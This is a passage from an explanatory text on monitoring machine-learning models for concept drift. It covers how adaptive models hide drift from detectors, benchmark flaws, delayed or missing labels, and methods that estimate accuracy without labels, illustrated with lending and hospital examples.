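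Minato and colleagues measured how often this happens using the moving boundary from the earlier example, which let them set the size of the error jump. At a threshold of 25, the monitor detected no changes with a jump below 0.11, because the signal was too weak. It detected 92% of changes with a jump of about 0.33, but only 4% with a jump of 0.50. At a threshold of 50, it detected fewer than 1% of changes of any size.

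Large changes are harder to detect than medium ones because the forest corrects them so quickly. The highest score after a change averaged about 5 for the smallest jumps, 33 for jumps of 0.19 to 0.25, and 19 for a jump of 0.50. These streams had almost no errors before the change, so the score is roughly the number of extra errors, and the forest made fewer in total after the largest change than after a medium one. Standard benchmarks would not have shown this, because the changes in SEA cause jumps of at most 0.21.

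Minato and colleagues also replayed the streams from the moment of change with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning in the surviving trees removed 98.6% of the excess errors, and replacing the first tree removed only 0.7%. But that first replacement had a large effect on the alarms. At a threshold of 50 and a jump of 0.33, the monitor detected the change in 49 of 100 runs when the forest could not replace any trees, in 18 when it could replace one, and in none when it could replace any number. When the score is close to the threshold, a difference of a few errors can determine whether there is an alarm.

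The problem also affects other detectors that accumulate evidence. On simulated financial series, Page-Hinkley detected none of 1,080 changes when it monitored the adaptive forest, but 932 when it monitored a single tree without internal detectors. EDDM detected none with the forest and 882 with the single tree. Minato and colleagues expect DDM to have the same problem, but at its default settings it raised too many false alarms for a fair test. They tested only abrupt changes and tree-based models, so the size of the effect for neural networks or slow drift is unknown.

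A missed alarm can matter to a model's users even if the model has recovered. If the bank's model adapts to the self-employed becoming riskier without triggering an alarm, its predictions may be fine, but the bank may also have to change its interest rates and reserves.

### False alarms from the updates themselves

The opposite problem occurs when a model always makes some errors. A chance cluster of errors can cause an internal detector to replace a good tree with a barely trained one. The new tree makes more mistakes, which the external monitor registers as drift.

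Minato and colleagues observed this on a stream of insect-sensor recordings that contains one gradual change. Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms when monitoring the adaptive forest and 7 when monitoring a single tree. Raising the threshold never brought the share of correct alarms above a third. The figure of 86 comes from only one recorded stream and may not be typical. But even on clean data in which nothing changed, the forest needlessly replaced a tree about once every 170 cases.

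### Remedies and their costs

Minato and colleagues tested several ways to make changes detectable again, including using ADWIN as the external monitor. ADWIN can detect a short, steep burst of errors because it does not need them to add up to a fixed total. With the adaptive forest, it found 1,063 of the 1,080 changes in the financial series.

However, this depends on how often ADWIN runs its test, a setting that users may overlook. In River, a widely used software library, ADWIN tests only once every 32 cases by default, while the detectors inside the forest test after every case. With those settings, the external ADWIN missed more than half of the changes with a jump above 0.35. When it also tested after every case, it missed fewer than 5% of the changes with a jump above 0.30.

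ADWIN also remains vulnerable to noise. On the insect stream with 86 alarms, its F1 score with the adaptive forest was 0.06, compared with 0.25 for Page-Hinkley with a single tree.

Another option is to lower the CUSUM threshold. Minato and colleagues describe choosing it by simulating changes of the sizes that matter, recording the highest score after each one, and setting the threshold low enough that 95% of the bursts at every size would cross it. In their simulations, a threshold of about 22 worked for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40. For jumps below 0.12, any threshold low enough to detect the change caused too many false alarms. No single threshold reliably covered the range from 0.20 to 0.50, because the forest recovers quickly from the largest jumps.

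The most dependable way to keep CUSUM and Page-Hinkley from missing changes is to use a forest that does not adapt. Its errors continue after a change, so the detector's score keeps rising until it crosses the threshold. In the simulations, Page-Hinkley then missed none of the changes with a jump of 0.25 or more. But after a jump of 0.50, the non-adaptive forest ended up about 74.5% accurate, while the adaptive one recovered to 98.5%.

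The bank could avoid most of that cost by running both models. The adaptive one would make the lending decisions, and a frozen copy would score the same applications only for monitoring. This takes more computing power, and someone has to replace the frozen copy after each confirmed change. Minato and colleagues propose a different design, in which the forest learns from new cases only after the external monitor raises an alarm. They have not tested it, and users would have to put up with the old model's errors in the meantime.

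### Judging a detector by the model's accuracy

Many researchers compare drift detectors by retraining a classifier after each alarm and measuring its accuracy. That accuracy is weak evidence of how well a detector works if the classifier can stay accurate even when the detector misses every change.

Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, tested this practice with a detector that raises alarms at random. Each artificial stream had 500 batches of 200 cases and 3 to 25 sudden drifts. A classifier trained on the first batch stayed unchanged until an alarm, when a newly trained one replaced it. Because Komorniczak knew when the drifts occurred, the study could compare the classifier's accuracy with direct measures of alarm quality.

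Accuracy was higher when the detector missed fewer drifts, as a good measure should be. But accuracy also rose with the false alarm rate and with the average distance between an alarm and the nearest drift. The pattern was similar for five types of classifier.

The design of the experiment partly explains this. A missed drift leaves an outdated model in place until the next alarm, which may be thousands of cases away. A false alarm only replaces a model trained on one batch with one trained on a more recent batch. A detector that raises many alarms at random will therefore catch some drifts early, and its false alarms will barely reduce the classifier's accuracy.

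The result for missed drifts is better supported than the result for false alarms. Komorniczak tied the frequency of alarms to the number of drifts in each stream, so the correlations do not isolate the effect of an additional false alarm. The paper also reports that accuracy rises with the average time between false alarms. That time is the inverse of the false-alarm rate, so one should fall as the other rises. On two of the seven types of artificial stream, the drifts barely affected accuracy, and accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the alarms.

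Bifet had raised the same objection in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), which describes how a "detector" that triggers a rebuild after a fixed number of cases, without detecting anything, can improve a classifier's accuracy. According to Komorniczak, this schedule gave better accuracy than every detector Bifet tested. In more recent experiments by Gower-Winter and colleagues, regular resets also often beat ADWIN and DDM.

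An experiment by Hinder and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They created streams of 1,000 cases without drift and reset three types of model at fixed intervals of 25 to 1,000 cases. They repeated this 200 times. More frequent resets lowered accuracy, as one would expect if each reset discards useful knowledge. Nearly all the models needed about 200 cases to get close to their best accuracy, so a model reset every 25 or 50 cases never reached that level.

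Drift explains part of the difference. A reset does only harm on a stable stream, but it may remove outdated knowledge on a stream that changes often. Bifet, however, attributes the success of blind resets mainly to the fact that successive cases often have similar outcomes.

### The flaw in the electricity benchmark

The Australian electricity records, which label the price in each half-hour "up" or "down", are one of the most popular tests for drift detectors. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, pointed out that the labels usually come in long runs of "up" or "down".

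A rule that repeats the previous label benefits from these runs. "Down" makes up 58% of the labels and "up" 42%. If successive labels were independent, two in a row would match with a probability of

0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 0.51

In this dataset, a rule that predicts each label will be the same as the previous one is right about 85% of the time, without looking at any inputs. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* compares this rule to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's.

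Žliobaitė then showed how this rewards meaningless alarms, using a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label has been more common since its last restart. If it never restarts, it always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. If it restarts after every case, it repeats the latest label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rises as random restarts become more frequent, even though the restarts have nothing to do with drift.

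Many sophisticated methods do worse than simply repeating the last label, which is 85.3% accurate on these records. Of the 17 published accuracies Žliobaitė collected for them, 11 were lower. In the earlier comparison of PUDD with Page-Hinkley on the same records, both results with a neural network were more than ten percentage points below this rule's accuracy, so the difference between them is weak evidence that one detector finds drift better.

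Other popular datasets have the same flaw to different degrees. In *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly each label depends on the one before it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They then restarted an incremental decision tree at random and looked for the restart probability that gave the best accuracy.

| Dataset | Dependence on the previous label | Best probability of a restart at each case |
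|---|---|---|
| Forest types | 0.85 | 3% |
| Electricity | 0.70 | 1% |
| Poker hands | 0.38 | 4% |
| Nebraska weather | 0.26 | 0% |
| Airline delays | 0.15 | 0% |
| Parking spaces | 1.00 | 0% |

In the first five rows, random restarts helped on the three datasets with the strongest dependence but not on the other two. The parking data differ because the model received labels only from the previous day, so a restarted model did not have the latest label to copy. Dependence between cases therefore favors frequent restarts only if outcomes arrive almost at once, as most benchmark tests assume. A lender that waits a year for each outcome would not get this benefit.

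Gower-Winter and colleagues provide further evidence that fresh labels matter. On the electricity records, their adaptive random forest was right 88.3% of the time when it learned after every case, but only 81.1% of the time when it learned after every 50 cases, which is less accurate than the simple rule. On the forest data, its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.7% when it had to wait for 5,000 cases.

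### When resets help and when they hurt

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because Hinder and colleagues shuffled their real datasets, including the electricity and forest records, which broke up the runs of identical labels. A recently restarted model can benefit from the latest labels when the records are in their original order, but after shuffling, those labels are no more useful than older ones for predicting the next case. Resets can therefore raise accuracy in one experiment and lower it in another that uses the same records.

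Two of the streams in the comparison by Gower-Winter and colleagues help to test this explanation. One is the insect stream with abrupt changes, where ADWIN did better than regular resets. On that stream, predicting that the last label will repeat is right only 25% of the time. There are six classes to learn, and the 60 cases between resets include only about ten examples of each, so resetting that often hurts accuracy.

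On the Rialto stream, however, repeating the last label is never right, so runs of identical labels can't explain why regular resets still beat ADWIN there by 35% to 30%. The stream may contain frequent real changes that ADWIN missed or detected late, but nobody can check this without knowing when the changes happened.

Whether a reset helps depends on how much the old data would reduce the model's accuracy, how well the latest labels predict the next one, and how many cases the model needs for retraining. None of these is a property of the detector, so a comparison of detectors should report missed drifts, false alarms and delays on streams with known changes. If it also reports accuracy on real data, it should include as baselines a model that is reset on a schedule, without a detector, and a rule that always predicts the last label.

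A model can also use the dependence directly, without resets. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, propose giving the model the previous label as an extra input, or correcting its predicted probabilities with the formula

P(yₜ | xₜ, yₜ₋₁) ∝ P(yₜ | xₜ) · P(yₜ | yₜ₋₁) / P(yₜ)

The symbol ∝ means the results for all possible labels still need scaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model of the electricity market gives "up" a probability of 40% from the inputs alone, and the last half-hour was "up". In these records, about 82% of half-hours that follow an "up" are also "up", compared with 42% of all half-hours. The formula raises the probability of "up" from 40% to about 81%, which changes the prediction from "down" to "up". If a detector still improves the accuracy of a model that already uses the previous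 label, the improvement is less likely to come from copying recent labels.

Read (2018) goes further in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* and argues that drift itself makes cases dependent on one another. Someone who does not know when a change will come can learn from recent cases whether it has already happened. Read therefore recommends adjusting a model continuously, for example with small steps of gradient descent, instead of waiting for an alarm and starting over, which would destroy useful knowledge. But continuous adjustment that works well may also erase the errors that an external monitor needs, as learning in the random forest does.

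### What to log

The people who run a model can let it adapt and still find out what changed if they store each original prediction, the version of the model that made it, and the outcome when it arrives. Recalculating old predictions with the current model would make past accuracy look too good, because the current model has already learned from those cases.

The log should contain the date of each update, the reason for it (a schedule, an alarm or a manual decision) and the range of cases used for training. An analyst can then check whether a fall in the error rate began before or after the update, and whether a burst of errors followed it. The log should also record each time someone restarts a detector, since a restart erases the evidence the detector has collected.

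Tree replacements inside an adaptive forest are worth recording too. Minato and colleagues point out that River counts them, and a sudden cluster of replacements may be the only visible sign of a change that the forest has adapted to. A single replacement means little because replacements also happen often on stable data.

The most useful addition is the error rate of a frozen copy on the same cases. Comparing it with the error rate of the live model narrows down what has happened:

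| Frozen copy | Live model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gets worse | Stays the same | The data changed, and the updates made up for it |
| Gets worse | Gets worse | The cases became harder to predict, or the updates have not caught up |
| Stays the same | Gets worse | An update damaged the model |

A change can leave both error rates the same if its effects cancel out, so the bank should also track the two kinds of error separately for each model.

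Finally, the log needs a baseline that does not change with every update. Suppose the bank refits its model each quarter and restarts its detector with the new model's error rate as the normal level. If the error rate starts at 8% and rises by one percentage point per quarter, it will reach 16% after two years, but the detector will only have compared rates at most one point apart. By the earlier formula for comparing two windows, detecting a rise from 8% to 9% takes about 9,600 loans in each window, more than three times as many as the bank makes in a quarter.

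*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) avoids this by extending Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts to models that change during use. The extended test averages the losses of successive versions, each on the cases it handled, and compares that average with a bound on the original model's error rate. Because this bound is fixed, a long series of small declines in accuracy can still add up and trigger an alarm. Like the original test, it reacts slowly after a long period of good performance, so the bank would still want a second detector that looks only at recent loans.

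## When true outcomes come late, are missing or are changed by the prediction

Comparing a live model with a frozen copy requires true outcomes, and so does every error-based detector. Outcomes can arrive months after a prediction, or never. They can also change because someone acted on the prediction.

### Late outcomes

*Label delay* is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. The delay often arises from how the outcome becomes known. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may learn of a fraud only when the customer reports it, and a subscription service can count a customer as lost only after a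 period of inactivity.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 90 days. The newest prediction the hospital can fully score is 90 days old. An error rate averaged over the latest 30 days of such predictions covers the period from 120 to 90 days ago, so on average it reflects the model's accuracy 105 days ago.

To detect a change, the hospital has to wait out the label delay and collect enough cases. The earlier formula for comparing two windows gives about 3,000 cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%, and about 155 to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. The table shows how long after the change the hospital would detect it.

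| Patients per day | Rise from 10% to 12% | Rise from 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 days | 92 days |
| 10 | 390 days | 106 days |

A better detector can shorten only the part beyond 90 days. For a large change in a busy hospital, that part is two days.

Using whichever outcomes arrive first can give a badly wrong error rate. Suppose the bank grants every loan and monitors its better model from earlier, which misses 40% of defaulters and has an overall error rate of 7.8%. Some borrowers default within three months, but those who pay on schedule take a year to repay, so all the outcomes known after three months are defaults. If the model catches early defaulters as often as later ones, its error rate on those loans is 40%. Leest and colleagues faced a similar bias in data from the lending platform LendingClub, where recent loans appear only if they ended early. To limit this bias,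 they tested only on loans from the first 24 months of their evaluation period.

A bank can avoid this bias by comparing loans of the same age. If the share of loans in default after three months rises from 2% to 3%, the bank has a warning nine months before the loans come due. The warning is less specific than an error rate, and it can mislead if borrowers start to default earlier without defaulting more often.

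### Missing outcomes

When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose the bank from the last example has 1,000 applicants and now refuses everyone the model flags. The model flags 48 of the 80 people who would default and 46 of the 920 who would repay. The bank makes 906 loans, of which 32 default, so its recorded error rate is 3.5%, while the true rate for all applicants is 7.8%. If half of the 48 refused applicants who would have defaulted become able to repay, the true error rate rises to 10.2%, but the recorded rate stays at 3.5%. The bank also can't tell from its records how many defaulters the model correctly flags, because it refuses everyone flagged and never sees whether they would have repaid.

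Without further assumptions, the bank can only calculate limits on the error rate. If all 94 refusals were correct, the rate is 3.2%, and if all were mistakes, it is 12.6%. The range is much wider when a lender refuses most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) analyzes LendingClub's data for 2012, when the platform issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, so 86% of the outcomes are missing.

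More data of the same kind does not narrow the range of possible error rates. In an example by Mansouri, an evaluator sees the outcomes of a quarter of a population, half of them positive, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes one person from another. A model that always predicts "negative" is wrong for 12.5% of the population if all the hidden outcomes are negative, and for 87.5% if they are all positive. The evaluator has the same records in both cases, no matter how many people they cover.

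Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called *reject inference*. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight the accepted applicants or extrapolate from them to refused applicants. These estimates are sound only if refused applicants behave like accepted ones with the same file. That is doubtful if a loan officer turned some of them down for a reason the file does not record.

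Mansouri makes this assumption adjustable by letting the odds of a positive outcome differ between hidden and observed cases with the same inputs by at most a factor of Γ. If 20% of accepted applicants with a certain file default, their odds of default are 1 to 4. With Γ = 2, the odds for refused applicants with the same file lie between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2, so between 11% and 33% of them would default. The data can't determine Γ, so someone has to choose it using knowledge of how the bank makes decisions. The method also requires that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. A bank that refuses everyone above a fixed risk score doesn't meet this condition, because the refused applicants have no accepted counterparts.

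The bank could meet the condition by approving a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it flags 200 people a month, it would make 10 extra loans a month, or 120 a year. If about 30% of these loans default, a year's loans would let the bank estimate the default rate to within about 8 percentage points. The bank would lose money on some of them, and it would still have to wait for them to come due.

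When outcomes are missing, choosing which ones to recover can make checks on a model more efficient. Mansouri hid known loan repayment outcomes and measured the remaining uncertainty about a model's largest losses. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of this uncertainty, while recovering the most informative 16% typically removed 61%. However, the hidden outcomes already existed, so this approach can't be used for refused loans, which have no outcome to recover.

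Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender's model accepts only the smaller group, which is 10% of the total. Every loan is repaid, so the recorded error rate is zero, although the model is wrong about 90% of applicants. Retraining on the accepted applicants pushes the model further in the same direction. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would produce a model that accepts everybody.

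Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping refused applicants in the training data and assigning them a pessimistic loss based on the highest and lowest plausible chance that they would repay. In a simulated lending market, this worked almost as well as retraining with every outcome. The result depends on having plausible limits on that chance, since limits of 0% and 100% are always correct but give no information about the applicants.

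### Outcomes changed by the prediction

A warning that leads to successful treatment looks like a mistake in the records. If the model predicts that a patient will have complications, and staff prevent them by treating the patient, the prediction counts as a false positive.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would have complications. The model would then have 60 false positives and 45 missed cases, an error rate of 10.5%. If staff treat all the flagged patients and prevent half of their complications, there are 80 false positives, and the error rate rises to 12.5%. Precision falls from 40% to 20%, even though the model predicts untreated risk as well as before and 20 patients have avoided complications. If a score also prompts effective care, a fall in precision such as the one in the Veterans study could therefore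 reflect either a worse model or the effect of that care.

Leaving out the treated patients distorts the measured error rate in a different way. If staff treat a random 80 of the 100 flagged patients, the 920 untreated patients include 12 false positives and 45 missed cases, an error rate of only 6.2%. The model looks better because the untreated group contains few high-risk patients. If staff come to trust the model more and treat more of the patients it flags, the error rate among the untreated changes again, even though the patients and the model have not changed.

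Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that monitoring untreated patients can still work if the monitor compares only patients with the same prediction. In the example, about 40% of the 20 untreated flagged patients have complications, which is the correct figure for all flagged patients. The comparison is valid under either of two conditions:

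- *Conditional exchangeability*: among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- *Time-constant selection bias*: staff may pick patients using information that the records lack, but the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients stays the same over time.

The second condition allows for doctors who recognize the sickest patients and treat them first. Suppose 40% of all flagged patients would have complications without treatment, but only 25% of those left untreated do. If the risk for all flagged patients rises to 50% and the 15-point difference stays the same, the rate among the untreated rises to 35%. That rate is too low as an estimate of the risk for all flagged patients, but it still shows the 10-point rise. If doctors also get better at recognizing the sickest patients, the difference grows and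 can hide the rise.

Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM detector on this principle and applied it to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When the model was left unchanged, the detector raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version remained well calibrated. The method needs some untreated patients at every level of risk that it monitors. If staff treat 80% of flagged patients, collecting enough untreated ones takes five times as long as it would if they treated none, and if they treat all of them, the detector has no data on that group. The simulations by Feng and colleagues also examine how too much trust in a model can delay detection of its decline.

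### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

A model's predicted probabilities are available immediately, even when outcomes are not. *Confidence* is the probability that a model gives to the outcome it predicts. If the bank's model gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying, it predicts repayment with 80% confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy without known outcomes is the average confidence over all recent predictions.

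Suppose the bank's model is 95% confident about 60% of applicants and 80% confident about the rest. The estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%. The table shows what happens after two changes.

| | Share at 95% confidence | Share at 80% confidence | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | 89% | 89% |
| More hard cases | 30% | 70% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
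| More hard cases, and the model is right on only 65% of them | 30% | 70% | 84.5% | 74% |

The estimate is correct in the first two rows because the confidence is calibrated, which means it equals the chance of being right. Accuracy is the average of that chance, so it equals the average confidence. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies this equality to each predicted class separately and notes that it holds "within calibration, not through drift."

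In the last row, real drift has broken the calibration, and the estimate is more than ten points too high. Virtual drift can break it too. Among applicants at 80% confidence, the model may be right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for another. If the second group becomes more common, accuracy at that confidence level falls, even if P(Y|X) does not change.

Many models are overconfident from the start, as *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out, so their probabilities need adjusting on labelled data. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes two common variants that also use labelled data. One of these, *difference of confidence*, estimates the fall in accuracy as the fall in average confidence since training, which cancels the effect of any overconfidence that stays constant.

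The other variant, *average thresholded confidence*, comes from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). If a model was right on 89% of old labelled cases, the method finds the confidence level that 89% of those cases exceeded. It then estimates current accuracy as the share of new cases above that level. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method still relies on the old relation between confidence and accuracy continuing to hold, and Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on one kind of data are seldom calibrated on another.

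### Two worlds with the same inputs

These methods will always depend on assumptions, however much they improve. Suppose the bank could be in either of two worlds, with the same mix of applicants and the same simple model, which predicts that everyone will repay. In World A, nothing has changed and the error rate is 8%. In World B, the real drift in the earlier example has happened, so the default rate of the self-employed has risen from 20% to 35% and the error rate to 11%.

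A monitoring method that receives only inputs and model outputs gets data with the same distribution in both worlds, so its results have the same distribution too. If it has a 5% probability of raising a false alarm in world A, it has a 5% probability of detecting the drift in world B. If it estimates the error rate, the estimate must on average be off by at least 1.5 points in one of the worlds, because the true rates are 3 points apart. Collecting more applications does not help, and neither does labelled data from the past, because both worlds have the same past.

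Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the set of possible classifiers is restricted, old labelled data and new inputs determine a model's accuracy on new data only if they also determine the new P(Y|X). Someone who knew the new P(Y|X) could build the best possible model, so estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary model is as hard as finding the best one.

Assumptions about the kind of drift can supply the missing information. If only P(X) has changed, an analyst can reweight old labelled cases to match the new mix of inputs and calculate the error rate from them. If only the base rate has changed and P(X|Y) has stayed fixed, the new mix of inputs reveals the new base rate, and the analyst can reweight the outcomes instead. (This requires the two outcomes to have different profiles.)

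The same data may fit both assumptions, even though the two lead to different answers. Suppose the self-employed share of applicants rises from 20% to 21%. Under virtual drift, the bank's error rate rises from 8% to 8.1%. Under base-rate shift, using the profiles in the earlier table, defaults must have risen to about 11% of loans, and so must the error rate. Garg and colleagues give a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both kinds of drift.

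Solozobov tested four monitors that don't use outcomes on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. They tracked the distribution of risk scores, the inputs and two measures of the model's uncertainty. When Solozobov changed only the relation between inputs and outcomes, none of the monitors' readings changed in any time window. This was certain in advance because the monitors don't use outcomes, but it shows how a whole set of readings can stay unchanged while a model gets worse.

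The limit also applies to methods that output a set of possible labels instead of a single prediction. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that guaranteeing a useful set for every class without new labels requires a restriction on P(Y|X).

### Correcting cheap labels with a few true ones

A small number of current labels can replace such assumptions. Zhang and colleagues use them in a method called *prediction-powered risk monitoring*. A second model, such as a larger neural network, predicts labels for many cases, and a few true labels correct for its mistakes.

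At each time step, there are n cases with true labels and N without. Write ℓ for the loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, y for a true label and ỹ for a cheap one. The estimated error rate is

(η/N) Σ ℓ(f(x), ỹ) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(x), y) − η · ℓ(f(x), ỹ)]

The first sum runs over the unlabelled cases and the second over the labelled ones. The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on cheap labels. The estimate is the ordinary error rate on the labelled cases when η = 0.

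For example, suppose η = 1 and proxy labels for 10,000 cases give an error rate of 6%. On another 200 cases, the proxy labels give 7% and the true labels give 10%. The proxy labels therefore underestimate the error rate by about 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%.

The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the proxy labels are, because their mistakes have the same expected effect in both sums and cancel out. Good proxy labels make the estimate more precise. Suppose that on 10 of the 200 cases, the proxy and true labels disagree about whether the model was wrong. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 200 true labels alone. Without proxy labels, the monitor would need about 360 true labels to reach 1.6 points.

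Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts. They prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the user chooses, without assuming anything about the quality of the second model's labels. The weight η sets how much the monitor relies on the second model, and it can be adjusted over time as long as it depends only on earlier data.

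In the experiments, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. On images with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the original test, which uses only true labels, did so at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a second test, a language model answered questions that became harder, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with cheap labels and step 530 without them.

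These gains are modest, cutting the delay by 20% and 12%, but they grow when a better model supplies the labels. With an adjustable η, the alarm on the question-answering task came at step 509 on average with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay for every method.

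The monitored model can also supply the predicted labels itself. These always match its own predictions, so the error rate measured with them would be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a loss based on the model's probabilities, and the alarm on the noisy images came at about step 760 instead of 790.

The true labels must come from the current distribution, so the method suits a hospital that can ask a radiologist to check one X-ray in sixteen on the day it is taken. It is much less useful to a bank, because loans whose outcomes are known today show how wrong the proxy labels were a year ago. The bank also can't correct the estimate for all applicants using labels from accepted applicants alone.

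### Learned errors and weighted ranks

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use no new labels. They train a second model on old labelled data to estimate the size of the first model's error on each case. They choose a cutoff above which a case is flagged as a likely large error, while limiting the share of cases flagged wrongly. After deployment, a rise in the share of flagged cases triggers an alarm.

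The method can ignore harmless changes in the inputs. Its limit on false alarms assumes that the relation between estimated and true errors still holds on new data, and Zhang and colleagues call assumptions of this kind difficult to validate. In the two-worlds example, the second model would give the same estimates for the self-employed in both worlds.

According to Solozobov, Prinster and colleagues (2025) developed a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm about harmful ones. It is one of the tests called *conformal martingales*, which rank each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and tends to grow when some ranks occur too often. Without a change, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

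The version by Prinster and colleagues weights the cases to allow for an expected change in the inputs, so its limit on false alarms depends on the weights describing that change correctly. The monitor can also indicate whether an alarm comes from a change in P(Y|X) or an extreme change in P(X). In general, distinguishing the two requires true outcomes, because the inputs can be the same with and without real drift.

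Solozobov also mentions work by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) on detecting model failures without labels. The two-worlds argument also applies to this work, so any guarantee of detecting failures must assume some limit on how P(Y|X) can change.

### Reproducing a change on old data

An apparent change in a model's inputs can come from the world or from the software that records them. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening may fall because people are losing interest, in which case more of them will leave, or because the software fails to match some users to their listening records and enters zeros instead.

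Each of the two causes requires a different way of estimating accuracy. Leest and colleagues compared two existing methods on simulations of both causes. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which assumes that the mix of users has changed. *Optimal transport* pairs new cases with old ones and uses the old cases' labels for the new ones, which assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed. The table shows how far each estimate of the model's F1 score was from the true value.

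| Cause of the fall in recorded listening | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when the change had the cause it assumes, but did worse than assuming no change when the change had the other cause or both causes at once.

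The method that Leest and colleagues propose handles both causes by recreating them on old data with known outcomes:

1. Find the recording faults from the system's logs. For example, age may be missing from 60% of new records.
2. Create the same fault in the old records by deleting ages at that rate and filling the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old records so that their mix matches the new one on inputs that the fault did not affect, such as country.
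4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much accuracy a repair would restore, which is useful because the most visible fault may not be the most harmful. In one simulated week at the streaming service, user profiles were missing for a substantial share of cases, but fixing this would have improved accuracy very little. Correcting the coding of payment methods would have improved it most.

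When records had missing values, estimates of the streaming model's accuracy were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points under the assumption of no change, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with the new method. The new method was usually the best on other datasets too. One exception was the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values, for which assuming no change gave the smallest error.

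The researchers created the faults and, in the main tests, specified which ones were present, whereas a company would have to discover them first. The method also assumes that outcomes still depend on the inputs as they did before. In a simulated twelve-week deployment of the streaming model, with outcomes arriving 37 days late, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers did not establish. None of the simulated faults caused the fall, and reweighting the inputs did not reproduce it.

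### Detectable, relevant and harmful shifts

A change in the inputs can be easy to detect without affecting a model's predictions. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties of a shift. A shift is *detectable* if a statistical test can find it, *task-relevant* if it changes information that the model uses, and *harmful* if it worsens a particular measure of performance.

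They demonstrated the difference on two neural networks that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Each network converts an image into 1,024 numbers and then calculates its outputs as weighted sums of those numbers. If W is the matrix of weights and h the list of numbers, adding any δ with Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs the same, because

W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ = Wh

Many changes to the networks' internal numbers leave the predictions the same, because the networks have only 18 outputs. Badea and colleagues made six such changes, all well within the range that real alterations to the images produced. A test that monitored the internal numbers correctly raised an alarm for all six, and a test that monitored the outputs never raised one.

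The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them, adding noise or rotating them. The internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the internal numbers lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs under study.

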